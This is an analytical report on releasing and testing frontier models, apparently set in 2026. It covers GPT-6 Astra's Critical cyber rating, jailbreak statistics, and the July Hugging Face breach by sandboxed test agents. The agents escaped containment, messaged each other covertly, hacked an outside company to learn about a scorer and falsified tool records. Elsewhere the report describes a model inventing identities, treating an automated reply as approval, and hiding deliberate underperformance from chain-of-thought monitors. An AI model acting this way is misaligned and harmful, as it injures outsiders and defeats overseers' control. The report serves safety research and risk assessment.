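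A shortage of computing power could limit training as well as experiments. Gundlach and colleagues found that past algorithmic progress was faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that many improvements help only when more computing power is available. If so, automated researchers could discover better methods that nobody has enough chips to use. Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation, that researchers looked for methods suited to large models because they expected to have more chips each year. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips might look for and find methods suited to the supply they have.

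A third possibility is that the acceleration starts and then fades. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process came to need no computing power at all, training would be only twice as efficient, by the same arithmetic as in the coding example. Some parts of the work also have a fixed limit. For example, software that runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast on that chip. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that positive feedback need not lead to runaway growth.

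Progress in AI can increase the supply of computing power, because more capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. Those chips then help produce more capable AI. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* therefore adds investment in chips to the older question of whether self-improvement can outpace diminishing returns. In the model Cunningham and colleagues build on, spending on chips and data could in principle sustain an acceleration even if AI contributed nothing to research. This would be slower than a software acceleration, since companies have to build data centres and find electricity for them, and the slow spread of AI through the economy would delay the revenue.

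An acceleration might also be narrow. AI improves fastest at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as code and mathematics, and those skills help most with optimising algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than one that covers most economically valuable work. A narrow acceleration would still make oversight harder if the systems became much better at writing software than at explaining it to the people who review it.

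Experiments inside AI companies could settle much of the dispute about computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, perhaps with AI agents supplying the labour to reduce the cost. A cheaper alternative would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

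## GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model rated at the highest cyber risk level

When an AI company finds a dangerous ability in a new model, it has to decide whether to release the model, and a test score alone is not enough to decide this. OpenAI faced this decision in the summer of 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, the model that later took over AISI's hardest simulated network. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, sets capability thresholds for several kinds of severe harm. A model that reaches the High threshold needs extra safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical, the highest threshold, also needs them during development. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical for cybersecurity, and the company began releasing it two days after announcing the rating.

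### From the first warning to release

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reported that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gave the evidence on Astra and the July breach of Hugging Face as reasons to strengthen monitoring and containment during training. The company had paused some training for two weeks after the breach, and it held back a large training run until 28 August.

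OpenAI announced the Critical rating on 1 September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company also judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". It released Astra on 3 September as the most capable model it had broadly deployed, but with limits on security work. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security tasks such as creating proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that demonstrate a flaw by using it. OpenAI at first allowed only a small group of testers to use Astra for these tasks, and planned to extend access to verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

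*OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a further version, launched on 5 November, which OpenAI built to keep research on software flaws within its authorised scope. After shelving an intermediate model, GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. It covers GPT-6.2 Astra and the lighter GPT-6.2 Sol, both rated Critical. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the default restrictions are now stricter and that OpenAI acknowledges both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security work.

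### What the Critical rating describes

A model is rated Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also rated Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal. Neither condition depends on who will have access to the model, what they will want from it or which requests the safeguards will block.

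The strongest evidence came from tests in which OpenAI's security experts set a goal and supervised the model for safety but gave it no hints. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and turned them into a working attack in 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra broke through the access controls of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

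Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspects that the model had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded with a different one that it had memorized. Infobae reports that Astra succeeded in 31.5 percent of attempts on flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after its training data ended. The two scores also differ because ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds.

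Irregular, the outside testing company, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The threshold does not specify how many systems count as "many" or how much protection counts as "hardened", so another assessor could have decided that Astra fell just short. OpenAI's stricter reading is defensible because a longer test or better tools might have revealed more ability.

OpenAI's biology tests show most clearly how a capability rating excludes the effect of safeguards. A model normally gets no credit for a question it refuses to answer, so training it to refuse can make it look less knowledgeable. OpenAI therefore also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. On one test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63 percent by the normal method and 90 percent with refusals counted as correct, against a threshold of 80 percent. The lower score is closer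 to what a user would receive. OpenAI used the higher score, which is an upper limit on what the model knows, when it rated Astra High for biological and chemical risk.

### What users can get from the model

OpenAI based its release decision on separate tests of how much security work the same model would complete under standard access and with Daybreak Blue.

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
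|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating proof-of-concept exploits | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating attacks to test defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Astra completes about 38 times as many of the exploit tasks with Daybreak Blue as it does under standard access. The model is the same in both cases, so the whole difference comes from a deployment constraint. Standard users also get slightly less help with these tasks from Astra than from GPT-5.6 Sol, even though Astra is the more capable model.

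OpenAI designed the tasks to check whether defenders could still do useful work, so the 2.4 percent figure does not measure how often an attacker would succeed by disguising a request or trying repeatedly.

Several safeguards produce the lower figures. OpenAI trains the model to refuse, and software called classifiers screens requests and answers for dangerous content. If a classifier flags a message, a second model decides whether to block the answer. OpenAI also reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger these systems. A separate monitor checks for signs that Astra is doing something its user did not authorise.

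Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that false alarms could slow or stop legitimate users' work, even on tasks unrelated to security.

### Thresholds for computing power, capability and risk

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of GovAI, 2024) compares ways to decide when a model needs extra precautions. A developer or regulator can set a limit on the computing power used in training, on what the trained model can do, or on how much harm it is likely to cause. Computing power is the easiest to measure, and a developer can calculate it before training starts. But it is a poor guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power.

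A capability threshold, such as OpenAI's Critical level, is closer to the harm but still leaves out safeguards, attackers and victims. A risk threshold addresses the harm directly. For example, Koessler and colleagues suggest requiring that the chance of criminals using a model to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider this better in principle because the developer must say how much harm is acceptable. A risk threshold also accounts for how well safeguards work.

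They nevertheless advise against making decisions on risk thresholds alone, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. For example, Righetti's model of biological attacks puts the annual chance of an epidemic with AI at 1.05 percent, but the range runs from 0.15 to 12.75 percent, an 85-fold difference. If a regulator set the limit at 1 percent, the central estimate would just exceed it, but a developer could cite plausible assumptions that put the risk at 0.15 percent.

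Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define a risk threshold, use it to set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They would give risk estimates more weight as estimation methods improve, and they think regulators should decide how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI follows the last part of this advice more visibly than the first. The 2025 version of its framework counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not set an acceptable probability of such harm. For Astra, OpenAI assessed three catastrophic scenarios, in which attackers spread malicious code through a widely used system, disrupt critical infrastructure, or break into international financial systems. The system card gives no probability for any of them. "Sufficiently"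 could therefore mean a yearly chance of 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000. For a loss of $100 billion, the expected yearly cost would be $1 billion at the higher probability and $10 million at the lower.

A safety advisory group, and then OpenAI's leadership, used an internal report on the safeguards in making the decision. The company says it withholds parts of that report because they could help attackers. That is a good reason to keep a filter's details secret, but a weaker reason to withhold an overall probability.

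Anthropic assesses both capability and risk. On capability, it treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, as having reached its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons, but not the next one, for novel weapons. It also rates the risk from misalignment (harm from a model that pursues goals its developer did not intend) as "low", taking into account how the model tends to behave and the controls around it. But without a numerical scale, readers cannot tell whether Anthropic's "low" is higher or lower than the risk OpenAI considers sufficiently minimised.

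EU rules use computing power, capability and risk at different stages. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and requires the provider to assess and reduce that risk. The EU's code of practice for such models (2025), which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, describes how to do this. Providers estimate the probability and severity of each systemic harm, then compare the model with risk tiers that they define mainly by capability. They must also leave a margin for error.

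As written, this requires more than either company publishes about its models. But the code allows estimates in words as well as numbers, so a provider could comply with a rating such as "low". Providers send their reports to the EU's AI Office, and outsiders may never see the full estimates.

### AISI's test with the cyber classifiers off

AISI tested a pre-release version of Astra for a different danger, attacking someone without being asked to. The researchers gave it hard security challenges in a simulation where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other language models simulated the responses of websites and software, so no real system was at risk. AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking.

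According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the challenge in 29.2 percent of runs, compared with 6.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the real target relies on. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

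The rate of such behaviour depended heavily on the wording of the instructions, so it isn't a fixed property of the model. In earlier results that OpenAI published at launch, AISI had found the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12 percent) when the instructions didn't mention internet access. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, the rate fell 30-fold, to 2 in 500.

To estimate how often the released product would do this, an analyst would need more than the test result:

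harmful attacks per year = relevant tasks × attempt rate × share the safeguards miss × share that cause damage

Suppose customers give Astra 100,000 difficult security tasks a year with internet access, the safeguards miss 1 percent of attempted attacks, and every missed attempt causes damage. If 0.4 percent of tasks led to an attempted attack, there would be four harmful attacks a year. If 29.2 percent did, there would be 292. AISI's test provides evidence about how often one kind of task leads to an attempted attack. It does not measure the number of tasks, the share of attempts that safeguards miss, or the share of missed attempts that cause damage.

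Even the attempt rate may not hold in real use. Astra often considered whether its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets that it believes are fake, the 29.2 percent rate is too high for real use. The rate could also be too low for other kinds of task, because a model may behave better than usual when it suspects a test. AISI concludes that the model might attempt such attacks outside a simulation, and notes that OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to block them.

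The test therefore suggests that OpenAI can't rely on the model's own restraint in this situation. Its safety case for the release depends instead on the classifiers and monitors, and the test does not show that they fail.

OpenAI had drawn a more favourable conclusion from its own tests. In one, it gave models nearly impossible hacking tasks and planted a vulnerable service nearby that they had no permission to attack. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the service 56 percent of the time and that Astra never did. AISI ranked the two models in the opposite order. One likely reason is that OpenAI modelled its test on the Hugging Face breach, so Astra's training may have corrected that failure without preventing a different one. Another is that AISI's 29.2 percent counts completed attacks, and a more able model will complete more of the attacks it starts.

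Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* criticises OpenAI's launch announcement for leaving out the independent findings, although the system card included them. OpenAI has since added a warning to the card that finding no failures in its tests does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

Evidence from ordinary work gives much lower rates. OpenAI had Astra redo 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and used a monitor to look for serious misbehaviour, such as bypassing security controls. The monitor flagged 34 tasks, or about 630 per million, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This result is a better guide to everyday coding than AISI's test, but it is little help in predicting what Astra will do when a customer gives it a hacking problem it can't solve.

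AISI describes the search for failures not seen in earlier models as an "urgent and open technical question". The search is harder when models recognise tests. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41 to 51 percent of samples at its two highest reasoning settings. Apollo therefore does not regard low rates of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence in either direction.

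The Zero Energy network tests were also run with safeguards off. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that in these tests a router error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and that AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

### Getting past the safeguards

OpenAI's claim that little risk remains would be wrong if attackers could reliably bypass the safeguards. On a set of cyber jailbreak prompts, Astra refused 91.5 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. The comparison is biased in Astra's favor because OpenAI generated the prompts with programs instructed to defeat earlier models. To check whether the improvement was more general, OpenAI took half the prompts from a program whose attacks it had not used in training.

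An attacker can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be 59 percent. These results are for the model alone. In the released product, the classifiers would also have to miss the request. OpenAI trains its biological refusals separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail together. This is sensible, but the system card does not report how often both fail on the same prompt.

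A universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, is more dangerous than a narrow one because attackers can share it. By December 2025, AISI's testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they examined. But according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. If the time rose from 10 minutes to 400, hiring an expert at $100 an hour would cost about $670 instead of $17. Either sum is small compared with the proceeds of a large theft, so the delay mainly deters casual attackers and gives the developer more time to notice the attempt.

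OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make them hard to find. Its automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. This is good evidence that there is no easy bypass, but weaker evidence that the safeguards would stop an attacker who splits a project into harmless-looking requests across several accounts, a method that OpenAI includes in its threat model.

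Each release also needs new evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, Infobae reports, and OpenAI tightened their refusals in response. GPT-6.2 Sol succeeded in 50.5 percent of attempts on the recent browser flaws, compared with 31.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra, and cost a fifth as much per token. A September estimate of what attackers could afford was therefore out of date by November.

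### Monitoring a model that can hide its reasoning

OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. The monitors run while the model works, so a harmful action can occur before they intervene. They also cannot automatically pause some requests made through OpenAI's developer API, because those requests contain nothing that links them into one conversation.

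OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, researchers told both models to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 percent of Astra's. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform in secret. This weakness affects the capability rating as well as the safeguards, since a model that hid its ability might be rated below the threshold.

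OpenAI replies that these results mostly come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade detection, and that Astra is less inclined than its predecessor to break rules. In a related experiment, monitors that could also see Astra's actions caught every attack on the planted service. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent text.

The blogger thezvi is less reassured in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He notes that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and he expects such monitoring to soon have little value where it matters most. The trend supports his concern, although monitoring actions would still have some value even if the written reasoning became useless.

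### Stolen weights and similar open models

Most of these safeguards work only while OpenAI runs the model. A thief with a copy of the weights could run it without classifiers, monitors or account checks, and could train away its refusals. If q is the yearly chance of theft,

expected loss = (1 − q) × loss with safeguards + q × loss without them

Suppose the model would cause $10 million of harm a year with safeguards and $1 billion without them. A 1 percent chance of theft would raise the expected loss to $19.9 million, adding about as much as the harm that occurs despite the safeguards. OpenAI has not published an estimate of q, but it says it encrypts Astra's weights, restricts access to them and limits what can leave its networks. For GPT-6.2 it also strengthened protections against unauthorised distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on an existing model's answers.

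Attackers could also avoid Astra's safeguards by waiting for a similarly capable model that anyone can download. If open-weight models still trail the best closed ones by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, such a model would appear between January and April 2027.

A residual-risk claim about one product is harder to interpret once a comparable open model exists, because a jailbreak of Astra then adds little to what attackers can already do. The added risk from Astra would fall even as the total risk from AI-assisted attacks rose. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework lets the company relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. Each company could then justify weaker safeguards by pointing to the others.

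OpenAI responds by giving defenders access first, so they can find and fix flaws before attackers have equivalent models. The company introduced this access in stages, and GPT-6 Cyber came out two months after Astra. That delay used up much of a four-month lead.

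## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: harm before release

Most of Astra's safeguards protect the public from people who use the released model. During an internal OpenAI test in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI ran the test to find out what its models could do and what safeguards they would need.

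There are three main accounts of the event. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is the victim's account, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises the company's own technical report. The third is by outside researchers. OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report what they found in about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

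### From a sealed test to another company's servers

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking so the results would reflect the models' full ability. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The agent had no internet access but could install software through an internal service.

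In early July OpenAI started tens of thousands of these agents. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Some also reached the internet. On 10 July one agent found and shared Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. The next day, agents used previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own code on its servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

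According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also obtained credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later finding that the agents accessed only five datasets of customer content, apparently connected to the test. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software packages.

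The company still had to rebuild machines, replace credentials and bring in forensic specialists. The published accounts describe this damage in terms of systems and data rather than money, so it can't be compared with a forecast of annual losses like SaferAI's.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of AI and had shut out the remaining agents by 13 July, two days after agents first ran code on its servers. Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for detecting an intrusion. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the breach, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected. OpenAI linked the attack to its own test only on 20 July, after agents had also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

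### How a test turned into harm

The estimates in earlier sections mostly assume that a model becomes dangerous when people outside the developer get access to it. A fraudster or terrorist then has to decide to use it, and the developer's safeguards may stop them. In this breach, no outsider had access to the research model, nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and OpenAI had deliberately turned off many of the usual safeguards. An analyst who counted only harm after release would have put the risk from this model at zero.

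A more complete estimate would add a separate term for testing and training:

expected harm from testing = number of runs × chance that a run reaches an outside system × average damage

This term can be large even if tests are much rarer than ordinary use. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. With a 100-fold difference, 10,000 runs under test conditions would produce as many attempts as a million under production conditions.

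A test with safeguards off is meant to show the inherent risk. If the agents can escape the test environment, running the test exposes other people to that risk.

Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The company instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The safeguards therefore slowed the defenders and had no effect on the attackers, whereas residual-risk estimates are normally based on the opposite assumption.

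### Faulty containment, the agents' conduct or their number?

There is good evidence that containment was faulty. Agents in training had reached the internet through the same internal service in May, and a team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity late that month. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but OpenAI's responders advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, the company rebuilt the service and restarted its cybersecurity tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The monitors that read models' written reasoning were also not running on the cybersecurity tests.

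Better containment would have stopped the breach, but weak containment doesn't explain why the agents attacked another company. Their instructions limited them to the intended flaw, and Wijk and colleagues found no agent that concluded the attack was part of its task. Many wrote that it was out of scope or unethical, but then took part. Of the 533 agents active on the message board as the attack gathered pace, more than 90 percent joined in. A few refused, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset for access because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get into a system). Three to six agents considered alerting a person, but none did.

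Impossible tasks seem to have led to much of this conduct. Before the breach, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22 percent), and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already worked out the hidden answer by cheating, but assumed that the automatic scorer would reject it unless they had used the intended flaw. According to Wijk and colleagues, most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the scorer, whereas Hugging Face inferred that they were trying to steal solutions. OpenAI's scorer in fact checked only the answer, so the attack did not help them.

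Training probably contributed too. OpenAI re-examined a training run behind the research model and found that forbidden communication and attempts to probe the infrastructure had both become more common as training went on. The run had sometimes rewarded such behaviour. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

The 100-fold drop is the strongest evidence that conduct mattered, because it comes from an experiment that changed the agents' instructions and software rather than from reading transcripts. But OpenAI based that experiment on the breach, so the drop may be smaller in a different kind of test.

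The attack got so far because there were many agents and they coordinated. Suppose an attack requires two discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 200 chance of making each one. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one agent makes both is about 2 percent. If they share what they find, one agent can make the first discovery and another the second, and the chance that the group makes both rises to about 94 percent.

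In the attack, one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. A second reproduced it and published the method, and a third ran code on the servers about 11 hours after the first discovery. Agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of completing a task but would give the others information. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

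Coordination on this scale isn't necessary for a breach, however. At Anthropic, six test runs were enough to break into three organisations.

Much of this evidence comes from an investigation that did not cover the training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own network or the adequacy of OpenAI's response. Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on Sol had taken part in the attack. They acknowledge that Sol made errors and may have described the agents too charitably. The agents had falsified tool records in about 7 percent of the transcripts. The falsifications that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious experiments, but they might have missed subtler ones.

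### Other breaches, and why the number of runs matters

Anthropic looked for similar events after OpenAI announced its involvement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and entered the systems of three organisations without authorisation. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and dates the earliest case to April. The models were searching for hidden information in security exercises and treated real systems as part of the exercise. This failure differs from the one at OpenAI, where many agents wrote that they were going out of bounds.

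Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches by their agents, and another 2026 case involved access to a Medicare portal. AISI reported that 10 of 122 test runs included unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Counts like these are little help in estimating how often agents misbehave unless the number of runs is known. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* notes that Anthropic's three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006. AISI had 10 affected runs, only four more than Anthropic, but its rate was about 1,900 times as high.

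| What happened | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 Claude runs involved in a breach | 141,006 runs that could have reached the internet | 0.004% |
| 10 AISI runs with unsanctioned actions | 122 runs | 8% |
| About 700 OpenAI agents joined the attack | 20,000 agents, if that many started | 3.5% |
| The same 700 agents | About 1,200 agents on the message board | 58% |

The difference doesn't mean the models AISI tested were 1,900 times as dangerous. An unsanctioned action is a broader category than a breach, and Anthropic's total includes every run that could have obtained internet access, whether or not it did. If only 60 of those runs had reached the internet, six breaches would be a rate of 1 in 10.

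The Hugging Face figures show the same problem within a single event. The 3.5 percent rate can help estimate how many agents in a similar test might join an attack, while the 58 percent rate describes agents that had already found the others. Neither is a reliable forecast, because the 700 agents influenced one another and so are closer to one observation than to 700. AISI's rate would be uncertain even if its runs were independent, because 10 out of 122 is compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 4 to 15 percent.

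A missing denominator can also make one model look safer than another. GPT-5.6 Sol ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and the research model ran nearly all the rest. That could mean that Sol agents were less likely to join, or that OpenAI had started fewer of them.

### Limiting what agents can reach

The *Loss of Control Playbook* by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research proposes a way to reduce such risks without first measuring them precisely. Because the role of a model's capabilities and inclinations in a loss of control is poorly understood, the researchers focus on three things that people can set from outside the model: its deployment context (where it works and for what purpose), its affordances (the tools and resources it can use to affect the world) and its permissions (what it is authorised to do with them). They advise developers to consider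 every action a tool could make possible and to grant only the permissions a task needs.

The researchers also rank losses of control by how severe they are and how hard they are to stop. The categories range from "deviation", which covers limited harm that people can contain fairly easily, to human extinction. Based on the damage reported so far, the Hugging Face breach is a deviation.

The breach supports much of this advice. OpenAI gave agents a service for installing software, and the agents used it to communicate and to reach the internet. Many workloads shared one set of credentials for the service. A review of everything the service made possible might have led OpenAI to isolate it sooner, and the company has since adopted several measures of this kind. The playbook lists AI research and development among the high-stakes settings, so its advice isn't limited to products on sale.

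But the breach also shows how hard it is to assess risk without considering capability. Although OpenAI had not given the agents permission to use the internet or talk to each other, they communicated by leaving messages inside the installation service and reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in it. A developer can't tell whether a restriction will hold without estimating how well the agent can break it. The agents also gained the work of hundreds of other agents, a resource that would have been difficult to list in advance.

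Stix and colleagues partly anticipate this. They warn that future systems might gain access on their own, and they recommend monitoring and emergency plans as well as restrictions. Their approach is still useful when capability is uncertain, provided developers assume that each restriction may fail. Estimates of realised risk should give less weight to any single restriction when the model is more capable.

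### Were these just badly configured tests?

A less alarming reading is that these were ordinary security failures in unusual circumstances. bne IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed a "configuration error" for giving its models internet access. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* argues that the Hugging Face attacker used familiar methods, though with new speed and autonomy, and that the lessons are old ones, such as isolating systems that run untrusted code and limiting what each credential can do. The agents had also been given hacking tasks with safeguards off, which is not typical AI use, and they took little customer data.

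This reading fits Anthropic's cases better than OpenAI's. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, and the agents escaped by combining several unknown flaws. The agents then broke into a working company with its own defenders, whereas Palisade's self-replication tests used servers that researchers had deliberately left vulnerable.

Luck also helped limit the damage. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process probably shut them down. Activity had therefore fallen sharply before Hugging Face locked out the rest, and OpenAI did not yet know about the attack. The agents could have done more damage with the credentials they held.

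Still, nothing in the reports shows that the agents were trying to cause damage for its own sake. They were trying to get a better score, and one that could have rebooted or deleted Hugging Face's machines chose not to on ethical grounds. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether agents would do something more harmful in other circumstances. The breach is good evidence that tests can harm outsiders, but much weaker evidence of how severe that harm could become.

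Legal liability may influence how carefully developers run such tests. Schneier on Security asks why nobody has charged OpenAI under the US computer crime law, and compares the breach to the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A prosecutor might struggle to show that OpenAI intended the intrusion. If victims can't recover their losses either, developers will have less reason to consider damage to outsiders when deciding how much to spend on containment.

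### What developers changed

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. The two-week pause in August covered reinforcement learning on models meant for release. The company also moved staff to security and alignment work, and began training models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

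Monitors must now read the reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools. When a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In July, the agents first managed to run code on Hugging Face's servers about 11 hours after they first accessed files there, so a pause within 30 minutes of an alert would have been fast enough.

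OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But it had improved the monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour better after studying the incident, so the result doesn't show how well they would catch new kinds of behaviour. They may also catch less of what Astra does, because it can hide its intentions better than Sol.

Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also records a temporary halt in training, stricter security rules and organisational changes.

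In September, after OpenAI had made its first set of changes, an agent in a training run again reached an outside service. OpenAI paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI resumed releases with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so shelving the earlier version delayed its next flagship model by only a few weeks.
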